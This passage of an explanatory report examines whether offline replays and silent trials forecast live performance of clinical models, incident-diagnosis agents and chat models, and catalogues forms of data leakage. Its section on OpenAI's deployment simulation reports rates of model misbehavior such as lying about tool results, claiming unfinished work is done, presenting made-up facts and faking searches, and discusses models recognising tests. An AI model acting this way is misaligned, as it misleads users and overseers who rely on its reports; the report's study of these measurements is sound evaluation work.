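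The team first suspected that the patients had changed. The infants in the trial were younger, 35 weeks old on average against 61, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. JPEG compression slightly alters an image in ways that a person wouldn't normally see. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and ran the model on them again, the AUROC jumped to 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored 0.91. A simpler version without age and side scored 0.92.

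The second trial is better evidence that the repair worked, because the team had found the fix by experimenting on the first. The ground truth was also imperfect, since it depended on whether a child had surgery, and surgeons and families differ about when to operate. Testing on the original images could not have revealed the fault, because they had all been processed the same way. As at Michigan, how the data arrived mattered more than changes in the patients, which had been the more obvious explanation.

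### Silent trials in which performance held

The Michigan model and the repaired Toronto model both kept their scores on later patients. Researchers sometimes say a model has held up even though it did worse. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay more than three days. It was right for 88% of the children in the test set and for 77.6% of 1,052 admissions in a silent trial from January to June 2024. The researchers call the live results consistent with the earlier ones, but the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%.

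A different mix of short and long stays can't explain the drop, because the model got worse at predicting both. It caught 79% of the short stays and 91% of the long ones in the test set, but about 70% and 82% in live use. The model may still be useful. It, or at least a related version, did better than a panel of six clinicians on the past cases, and the study doesn't report clinicians' predictions for the live admissions. But a hospital that had planned its beds around 88% accuracy would have seen more wrong predictions than it expected.

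Hospitals sometimes deploy a different model from the one with the higher score. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* describes a hospital that put a reduced version of its model, with 32 inputs, into its records system to predict deaths after surgery. The reduced model reached an AUROC of 0.874 in live use, better than the 0.814 of the grading that anesthetists normally use. The full model, with 58 inputs, had scored 0.925. The difference of 0.051 is between two models, so it doesn't show that either one got worse on later patients, but a buyer who had seen only the higher figure would still have gotten lower performance than expected.

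The past tests in these studies were also of unequal quality, which makes the size of the gaps easier to understand.

| Study | Past cases used for the first score | Past score | Live score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ötles and colleagues | Patients from later years than the training data | AUROC 0.778 | 0.767 |
| Rigny and colleagues | A held-back part of the same records | Accuracy 88% | 78% |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Notes held back from development | F1 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.79, measured differently |
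| Morse and colleagues | A held-back part of the same records | AUROC 0.76 | 0.63 |
| *The silent trial*, first trial | A random fifth of the same records | AUROC 0.90 | 0.50 |

Only the Michigan team had tested its model on later cases before going live, and its gap was the smallest. Testing on a random split doesn't reveal the effects of changes in equipment and file formats, or of changes in care. Five studies are too few to prove that the choice of test explains the difference, and these five differ in many other ways, including that the Michigan model had by far the most training data. Still, a buyer has good reason to expect a larger fall from a high score on a random split than from a score on later cases.

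### How common are silent trials?

*STEP* (2026), a paper on software for running silent trials in pathology, reports that the 75 silent trials in a scoping review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues took place in 16 countries. That is few trials for a field that produces so many models, and they cover it unevenly. The *STEP* researchers believe that only one of the 75, their own, tested a model that reads ordinary stained tissue slides, the main basis for diagnosing cancer.

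The trials also vary widely in what they measure. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov complains that some of the technical scores had no clinical use, and that other trials reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model did in a clinic. This makes it hard to estimate a typical performance gap. Published trials may also be unrepresentative, since a hospital that drops a failed tool has little reason to write it up.

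Many of these studies are also small. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* describes a one-month silent trial at Heidelberg's university hospital, in which an agent proposed treatments for blood-cancer patients just before the doctors met to decide. The trial covered 64 cases, only nine of them leukemia. If an agent agreed with the doctors in 75% of 64 cases, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

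There is less evidence from after a tool goes live. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 for peer-reviewed studies of how clinical AI fares after development. Only some of the 18 studies they included followed a tool in use. The direct evidence was skewed towards radiology and rich countries.

### Testing at other hospitals

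External validation has a much longer history, and its results are mostly discouraging. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to build the models and 0.64 on patients from elsewhere. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the median advantage over guessing fell by nearly half.

About a third of that fall has little to do with the models, because the new patients were more alike than the original ones. They came from clinical trials, which tend to admit similar people, and it's harder to rank people whose risks are similar. When the researchers adjusted for this, the median rose to 0.68. The remaining fall, from 0.76 to 0.68, is still considerable. Losses tend to be larger the more the new patients differ from the original ones.

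Sepsis models have a similar history. One of those in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, fell from 0.86 to 0.75 when its developers tried it at another site. The best-known case is the sepsis model sold by Epic, the company whose records software many American hospitals use. Researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of it on their own patients in 2021, and the model ranked patients poorly and gave badly calibrated probabilities, as *The silent trial* recounts. Hospitals had by then adopted it widely. Each of them could have run the same kind of test on its own past patients before switching the alerts on. (Sepsis scores have a further weakness, as some of them draw on signs that doctors have already started treatment.)

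An average across hospitals can also be misleading for a single hospital. Researchers tested a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but Van Calster and colleagues report that a new hospital should expect a value between 0.63 and 0.87. Calibration varied even more. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, and the expected range for a new hospital was 23 to 189. A manager who knew only the average would have had little idea whether the model would greatly overstate deaths at their hospital or understate them by nearly half.

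### Why no model is validated for good

From evidence like this, Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2023 that nobody should call a prediction model "validated". They give three reasons.

Patients differ between hospitals even when all of them apply the same entry rules. In a study of ovarian tumors at 17 centers, 26% of the patients at specialist cancer centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% at the other centers. All the models ranked patients more accurately at the specialist centers.

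Measurements also differ. In another study of ovarian tumors, clinicians recorded whether each patient was taking hormonal therapy, and about 20% of the variation in the answers was due to which clinician asked. A model can also learn patterns in how the data were measured instead of signs of the disease. One model that detected hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture images from patients with similar characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the images on factors such as the make of scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

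The third reason is that patients, treatments and record-keeping change over time, and a model that prompts doctors to intervene may change the outcomes it predicts. A good result therefore shows only how a model performed in one place and period. Van Calster and colleagues point out that even a model that had done well in dozens of recent tests in varied settings could still fail in the next hospital. They want more testing, in more places and repeated over time, and they recommend a local validation study before any hospital starts using a model.

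A test on the buyer's own later cases deals with the first two reasons fairly directly, since it uses the buyer's own patients and measurements. The third still applies, although over a shorter period. External validation at other sites shows how much the score varies from place to place, and a tool whose score varies widely is probably also sensitive to changes at the buyer's own site. So besides testing the tool on its own recent outages, the hosting company should ask the vendor for the separate results from its thirty other customers, not only their average, and see whether its own result falls within their range.

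Researchers have had trouble supplying local evidence. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of it a major gap in knowledge about medical AI and propose silent trials to fill it. The Michigan and Toronto results support them on one point in particular, which is that a local test on archived records can use the right patients and still miss a fault in the live data feed.

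Local tests also need enough cases. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a validation study should have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group (infected patients, for an infection model). Michigan had 188 infections in a year, from nearly 27,000 stays. A hospital with 5,000 such stays a year and the same infection rate would see about 35, and would need almost three years of records to reach 100. A smaller hospital must therefore either accept a wide margin of error or include older cases that may not reflect its current patients and practices.

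## How well have replays forecast AI behavior outside medicine?

Most of the hospital studies had too few cases to support firm conclusions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, can rerun hundreds of thousands of old conversations with a new model before releasing it. In June 2026 it published a test of such replays, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They call this replay method deployment simulation.

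Most of the conversations are ordinary chats, so this isn't strictly an incident replay. The researchers count how often a model misbehaves, for example by making up the result of a web search, rather than scoring answers against a known cause. But like the hosting company, they have to ask whether results on past cases predict what happens next.

### How deployment simulation works

1. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, picks a user message in each and deletes everything after it.
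2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the AI graders that detect each kind, and measures how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

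A forecast can be right even if the graders make mistakes, provided the same graders are used before and after deployment. A grader that misses a third of the fabricated search results should miss about a third both times. A good forecast therefore shows only that the replay predicted the grader's count, which may differ from the true rate.

The study covers four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 behaviors it tracked, 11 are types of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

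Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, because the team worked out its forecasts for earlier models afterwards. It registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main analysis therefore uses forecasts that were updated after the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes the forecasts as pre-registered and leaves out the update.

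### What the forecasts got right

The simplest forecast is whether a behavior will become more or less common. Across the three model changes, the rate of some type of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have provoked bad replies in the past, was right in 7 (54%). Three of its six failures involved extremist content, for which no model gave a bad reply in the test, so the test couldn't predict a direction.

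The 92% is based on 13 cases, only four of them from GPT-5.4. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the usual test 9 times, both close to chance. The low accuracy there matters less because none of those changes is large and some may be random.

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table gives six of the 20 behaviors for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
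|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of the forecasts were very accurate. The rate of lying about tool results tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. The worst forecast, about 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

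Across all 20 behaviors and three releases (60 forecasts in total), the median error was a factor of 1.5. For example, if the real rate is 10, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a log scale.

The correlation of 0.91 overstates how good the forecasts were. The rates range from below 1 to over 300 per 100,000, and common behaviors tend to stay common, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

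### The forecast that nothing will change

The no-change forecast is hard to beat, and the team had registered a test of the simulation against it in advance. The test scores each forecast by how improbable it makes the observed counts, so a forecast of 1.7 does badly when the real figure is 35.2. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast (p = 0.66, so there is no sign that the simulation was better overall). The forecasts from before the release did no better (p = 0.64). The April forecasts at first looked more promising (p = 0.20), but the team then found that it had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had worsened the no-change forecast's score.

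Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favors a forecast of no change. The simulation's forecast was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the 9 cases where it changed by less.

This defense relies on knowing which rates changed a lot, which nobody knows before a release. Selecting those cases also selects the ones where a no-change forecast must do badly. A manager looking at the forecasts in advance could instead pick out the behaviors for which the simulation *predicted* a rate at least 1.5 times higher or lower than GPT-5.2's. The published figures include eight of these. The simulation was closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast for four of them and further away for the other four.

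The test covered only 20 behaviors and could easily have missed a modest advantage, so it doesn't show that the simulation is useless. The simulation did catch the tripling in lies about tools, which a no-change forecast could not have done. But any one large forecast change was about as likely to mislead as to help.

The hosting company can apply the same standard when it considers replacing its tool. If the current version named the right cause in 60% of last year's live outages, 60% is the no-change forecast for the new version. A replay score of 75% is useful only if replay scores have usually been closer to the live results than no-change forecasts have. The company can find out only by recording both forecasts each time and later comparing them with the live result.

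### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. The team separated these two causes by running one more replay after the release.

The team ran GPT-5.4 on real conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4. The model and the mix of conversations were the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any difference between the rates in the replay and in real use came from the replay environment. The team also compared two replays of GPT-5.4, one on its own conversations and one on GPT-5.2's. The environment was the same in both, so any difference came from the conversations. The errors from the environment and from the conversations can go in opposite directions and partly cancel.

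Most of the largest errors arose because the replay differed from the real environment. With a perfectly faithful replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. At Michigan, too, ranking performance fell because of the live data feed.

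The small effect of the conversations may not carry over to other settings. These models followed one another within months, in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. They also think sampling only the most recent conversations could have reduced this error.

Replaying a model on its own conversations is the same check as replaying a silent trial's outages from the archive, and an organization that already uses a tool can run it at any time. Suppose the hosting company's current version scored 60% on last year's outages live and scores 70% in a replay of them. The replay score is about ten points too high, so if the new version scores 75% in the replay, a reasonable guess for its live score is 65%.

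The OpenAI figures allow a rough test of that correction. The team published replayed and real rates of nine types of harmful content for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of GPT-5.4's replayed rate to GPT-5.2's would have cut the average error in forecasting GPT-5.4's real rates from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold. That gain is small, covers only nine behaviors, and could be luck.

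### What an organization's own data adds

The team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their transcripts. Replaying 100,000 of these chats gave an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat replays also predicted which of two models would misbehave less, but they were right only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

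OpenAI's own recent data clearly helped, though the outside data was better than one might expect for chats that are two to three years old. About two-thirds of the outside chats contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. The comparison can't separate the benefit of using OpenAI's own data from the benefit of using recent data.

The gap was much wider for behaviors involving tools and longer tasks. A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports that WildChat's errors on six such behaviors were about 37 times as large as on the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the average 3.6-fold error it gives for all eight misaligned behaviors it tracked, which include those six. The two numbers presumably come from different calculations, and only the direction seems safe to rely on. The direction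 makes sense because old chats contain little of the work that today's agents do. If a vendor demonstrates its tool on other customers' outages, the buyer should expect the same weakness wherever its own systems are unusual.

### Simulated tools for agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats, which require little more than the text. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and systems that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

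OpenAI's answer was to have a second language model play the part of the tools. The team took about 120,000 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The model standing in for the tools could draw on four things:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any failure;
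- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands;
- a database of past commands and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the team showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the four aids, the model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones.

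These results on realism are encouraging, but the forecast hasn't yet been checked, because the paper gives predicted rates for GPT-5.5 without the rates that followed. The original session also helps less when the new model approaches a task differently, which is when a buyer most needs the replay to be accurate.

Using a language model to simulate tool results is also riskier for diagnosis than for counting misbehavior. A plausible tool result is enough to test whether an agent lies about its tools, but testing whether it can name the cause of an outage requires a true one. If the hosting company never saved its payment service's log and a language model writes a realistic substitute, the invented log may contain no trace of the fault or may point to a different one.

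### Why models seldom recognized the replay as a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use. When asked whether complete conversations came from real use or from a test, GPT-5.2 classified as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those in each of six groups of conventional tests.

The model could recognize the conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". Replayed conversations lack these cues because real people wrote everything up to the last reply. When the model mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

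Williams and colleagues tested chats, but replays of real incidents should share this advantage as long as the reconstruction doesn't introduce cues of its own. For example, a snapshot might look artificial if every query about an irrelevant service fails.

### Tools that diagnose incidents

There is much less evidence for the hosting company's kind of tool. One of the best-known results is Meta's 2024 test, in which the tool's five suggestions included the responsible code change in 42% of past investigations. The tool first used rules, such as which team owns the affected code, to cut thousands of changes to a few hundred. A language model then picked the best five from each batch of up to 20 changes, repeating this until only five were left.

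Meta has published no live success rate for this tool, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it matched the 42% in practice. The engineers trained the model on about 5,000 examples built from past investigations with known causes, and they don't specify in their article whether the test cases came from a later period. Even a live success rate might not be comparable with the 42%. The tool withholds low-confidence answers in live use, so the rate would cover a different and probably easier set of investigations.

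*DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes another Meta platform, on which engineers turn their troubleshooting procedures into programs that run about 50,000 times a day. When someone edits a program, the platform reruns it on its past analyses, from the last 30 days by default, and blocks the change if errors appear. This only tests for regressions. For live use, the paper reports that the time taken to resolve incidents fell by 20% on average, but it doesn't report how often the programs were right.

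*Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, June 2026) reports live accuracy figures for Meta's AI agent, which had investigated more than 1,000 incidents. Its first hypothesis was correct about 40% of the time. The similarity to the 42% from 2024 does not show that the replay was accurate, because the 2024 tool was a different system that looked only for code changes and had five guesses instead of one.

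Mitra also reports that the agent's top hypothesis matched a senior engineer's about 80% of the time. This figure and the agent's 40% success rate may come from different samples. If they describe the same incidents, the engineers' top hypotheses were right at most about 60% of the time, because they differed from the agent's in only a fifth of cases. The agent's success rate would then be at most about 20 percentage points below the engineers'.

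Other companies also publish replay results and live results that measure different things. *KRCA* (Jiang, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that ranked the right service first in 88% of offline tests and the right type of failure first in 79%. For more than six months of live use, the paper reports a 77.3% cut in average diagnosis time. A tool can save time even if it is often wrong, if it gathers evidence that engineers would otherwise have collected by hand.

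Microsoft's security assistant sorts alerts about possible break-ins into real attacks, false alarms and harmless activity. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) reports an average F1 of 0.87 on a random fifth of past incidents, which the engineers had held back for testing. In live use, the tool gives an answer only when its estimated chance of being right is at least 90%, which covers 41% of incidents. Of the users who confirmed or dismissed its recommendations, 89% responded positively. That is close to the 90% target, but it includes responses to other kinds of recommendation, and analysts may have clicked "confirm" without checking.

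Very few published cases therefore give both a replay score and a live score for an incident tool on the same measure, and none of the cases above does. The closest is Meta's agent, as Ghosh and colleagues described it in October 2026. It found the exact cause in 45% of the live investigations that were scored, while the version in operational use scored 35% in a separate replay of past incidents. The scores for finding a useful direction were 60% live and 48% in the replay.

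The replay scores are lower than the live scores, the reverse of what the hospital studies found. One possible reason is that the replay used saved responses from Meta's monitoring systems only where they were available, and missing evidence makes an incident harder to investigate. But the scores also cover different incidents, and the live figure is the share of investigations that passed, while the replay figure is an average of graded scores. Because of these differences, a ten-point gap between them can't be read as an error in the forecast.

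The replay was more informative for comparing versions of the agent. Adding Meta's own procedures and controls to a general-purpose agent raised its exact-cause score on the same incidents by 11 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20). Meta also uses replays to test every proposed change to the agent's diagnostic procedures before adopting it, and the updated procedures later scored 20% to 40% higher than before. This is weak evidence for the replay, because few incidents had occurred since the changes and the mix of incidents may have shifted. Meta could properly compare replay with live performance by replaying incidents its agent has already investigated live and scoring both sets of answers the same way.

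## How can the answer leak into a replay?

Leakage spoils a replay when a later note, a fix or the tool's own memory of the incident lets the tool score well without diagnosing anything. The hosting company faces a high risk of this because its engineers wrote much of the record of each outage after it ended.

### Eight types of leakage

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 papers that had found errors in the use of machine learning across 17 fields. All 22 reported leakage, which affected 294 papers in total. Their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

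These totals don't show how common leakage is, because they depend on which fields someone has checked. A few of the listed reviews give shares. In IT operations, 3 of 9 papers used models trained on data from after the test period, as did 11 of 58 in software engineering. Correcting leaks can also overturn a conclusion. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a far older and simpler method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the complex models did not do meaningfully better.

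Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage. The examples in the table apply them to the hosting company's outages.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The vendor tunes the tool on all 200 outages and reports its score on the same 200. |
| Preparing training and test data together | The vendor fills gaps in old measurements with averages that include the test outages. |
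| Choosing inputs with the help of the test data | The vendor keeps the 20 measurements that best indicate the cause across all 200 outages. |
| Duplicates | One outage has two tickets, and the tool trains on one and faces the other in the test. |
| Inputs the tool couldn't legitimately have | The ticket has a "resolved by" field that names the database team. |
| Training on later data | The vendor tunes the tool on April's outages and tests it on March's. |
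| Related cases on both sides | One bad batch of disks causes six outages, three in each set. |
| Unrepresentative test cases | The test leaves out every outage whose cause the engineers argued about. |

Kapoor and Narayanan count the last type as leakage, even though no answer reaches the tool, because it also makes a model look better than it is. They mention a study of autism prediction that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

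AI agents can introduce the same errors in new ways. An agent can search for documents during the replay, and its language model's training data may include accounts of the incident.

### Records that change after the incident

Suppose an alert opens a ticket titled "checkout slow". The next morning an engineer renames it "checkout slow after payment release", changes the "affected service" field from checkout to payments and assigns it to the payments team. If the replay uses the edited ticket, the tool can read the cause in the title. Even with the old title restored, the other two fields would narrow the search from dozens of services to one.

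Diagnosis codes are a close equivalent in hospital records. Hospitals use them for billing and finalize them only after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using only these codes from 422,534 admissions. The AUROCs were between 0.97 and 0.98, better than those of published models that also used many other inputs from the same records. The models did so well because the codes included "brain death", "cardiac arrest" and "encounter for palliative care".

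The researchers trained the models on earlier admissions and tested them on later ones. This is normally good practice, but it didn't expose the problem because the codes for the later admissions were also assigned after the event. A buyer who insists on such temporal validation can therefore still get a badly inflated score.

A field can also reveal the answer indirectly. In one of the models, a code for a minor eye injury was the 17th most important input. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff may take the time to document small complaints when a patient is in no danger. Similarly, a long list of follow-up tasks on an old ticket suggests that the outage was serious, whatever the tasks are.

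This mistake is common. The team reviewed 100 prediction studies that used the same hospital's public databases. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 (40.2%) used that stay's codes as inputs, although the databases' documentation explicitly warns against it.

Leaks are harder to spot in free text than in a field. At Volvo, six of the 12 incident tickets contained the reporter's own theory of the cause. Some of these theories were misleading, but in one incident only the AI analyst given the theory found the right cause, and both experts gave its answer full marks. A theory written before the investigation is fair evidence, since a live tool would have it too, but the same sentence added the next day leaks the answer. Only the ticket's edit history can show when it was written.

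### Reviews and fixes that an agent can find

Many organizations connect their agents to a search index of internal documents so the agents can look up how a system works. In a replay of the payment outage, a search for "checkout slow" may bring up the review that engineers wrote a week later, with the cause in its opening paragraph.

Deleting that review removes only the most obvious copy of the answer. Other documents will reflect its conclusions, such as a planning note that proposes a memory limit for the payment service. The hardest to spot is probably the updated runbook (the instructions for handling common faults), which may now include a step, added because of the outage but not mentioning it, to check the payment service's memory after every release. Reviews of *earlier* outages should stay in the index, because the tool would have them in live use.

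Code history can leak the answer in a similar way. Suppose the engineers fixed the outage with a code change titled "limit stored messages in payment service". The replay may load the old version of the code, but version-control systems normally store later changes alongside it. An agent that lists the full history can read the title of the fix without finding the fault.

### Signs that staff had already spotted the problem

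Some information available at the time still makes a score misleading because it comes from staff responding to the incident. The best evidence is about Epic's sepsis model, which did poorly in the outside test at Michigan. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the model's apparent skill came from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

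The team used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. The model scores each patient every 20 minutes, and the team took the highest score up to a chosen moment, then moved that moment earlier. The strictest test counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis and before doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

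| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the definition and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the strictest test, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so the alerts were no better than picking patients at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, treatment had begun before the patient met the definition, so for most of these patients the middle row includes scores from after doctors had started to act. Part of the drop may instead be because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with fewer test results.

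Other sepsis models depend much less on these signals. Epic released a new version of its model in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when the team counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. One possible reason they give for the old version's poor results is that it used antibiotics as an input.

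The choice of signal matters too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, excluding scores generated after the orders for blood cultures and antibiotics made little or no difference, but excluding those generated after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75 under one definition of sepsis. Checking only antibiotic orders would have missed this drop.

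For the hosting company, the equivalent would be a tool that starts at 3:00 and sees that an engineer restarted the payment service at 2:55. If it then blames the payment service, it may only be repeating the engineer's view. Live use wouldn't expose this either, because the tool would see the restart there too. The 75% could therefore be an accurate forecast of how often the tool names the right cause but overstate how much it helps. The engineers can test for this by also scoring the tool on a snapshot that ends before anybody touched the faulty service.

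### A start time chosen with hindsight

Engineers who know how an outage began may start the replay at that point instead of at the first alarm. In the payment outage, the first alarm went off at 3:00, but engineers looking back can see that memory use began to climb at 2:47. If they start the replay at 2:47 and give the tool the surrounding ten minutes of data, they have already done part of the diagnosis, because nobody had a reason to start the tool then.

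Tools that predict incidents have a subtler version of this problem, which *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes for hospitals. Researchers often cut the records of patients with sepsis when sepsis begins, but keep other patients' records until discharge. The model can then learn that events near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, mean that the patient doesn't have sepsis. This is useless on a live ward, where every patient's record is still incomplete. Similarly, if the hosting company cut its outage days at the first alarm and kept quiet days until midnight, its model might learn that a completed nightly backup means no outage.

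The remedy is to choose when each replay starts by a rule that staff could have followed at the time. A diagnostic tool can start at the first alert of a given severity. A predictive tool can run every hour throughout the period, including the many days when nothing happened.

### Training on later incidents

Random splits are a common way for future data to get into training, and IT operations researchers have measured their effect. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) used two public data sets. The first covers about 627,000 computing jobs that ran on a Google cluster over four weeks, and models had to predict from a job's first five minutes whether it would fail. The second covers hard drives at the storage company Backblaze during 2015, and models had to predict from one week's readings whether a drive would develop errors the next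 week.

With 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, random splits gave average AUROCs of 0.98 for the Google jobs and 0.99 for the drives. When the training data all came from before the test data, the averages fell to 0.94 and 0.91. For the drives, this means that when the model ranked a positive example against a negative one, it got the order wrong 9% of the time instead of 1%.

The team then tested whether the lower scores were also more accurate. They built and scored models on the earlier half of each data set, using both kinds of split, and compared those scores with the models' performance on the later half, which stood in for the future. They repeated this 100 times for each combination. For a neural network on the Google data, the random split overestimated the later AUROC by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.004 for the split by date. Across both data sets, the most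 accurate forecasts all came from splits by date and the least accurate from random ones.

Random splits mislead here partly because failure rates changed. Backblaze's rate fell from 0.19% in the first month to 0.02% in the last, and a model trained on a random sample learns the failure rates of months later than some of the records it is tested on. The data also contain more than seven million records from about 41,000 drives, so a random split puts nearly identical records of the same drive in both the training and test sets.

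*Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (Wijesinghe and Hemmati, 2023) later repeated the comparison on models that look for abnormal sequences in logs, with mixed results. On a public data set of 11 million log lines, every model did worse with a split by date, though the best one only fell from an F1 of 87.5% to 85.5%. On 170,566 lines from a small service at a partner company, one model did much worse with the split by date, but LogAnomaly improved from 70.3% to 77.2%, and DeepLog improved even more, to 77.0%.

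The researchers suggest that one portion of the logs was enough to train these two models. That could explain why removing the leak didn't lower the scores, but it doesn't explain why they rose. The splits by date also used different test data from the random ones, and on a small data set this alone can move a score by several points. So the company can't correct a vendor's random-split score by subtracting a standard amount.

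Random splits can also favor the wrong tool. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a simple decision tree always had the most inflated scores. In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) argue that, for software that suggests products or films, overlap in time between training and test data makes the test easier and helps some kinds of algorithm more than others.

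An agent that looks up similar past outages can have this problem without any training. When the hosting company replays a March outage and the index includes a repeat of it from April, the agent finds a matching case that didn't exist in March.

### Prompts tuned on the test cases

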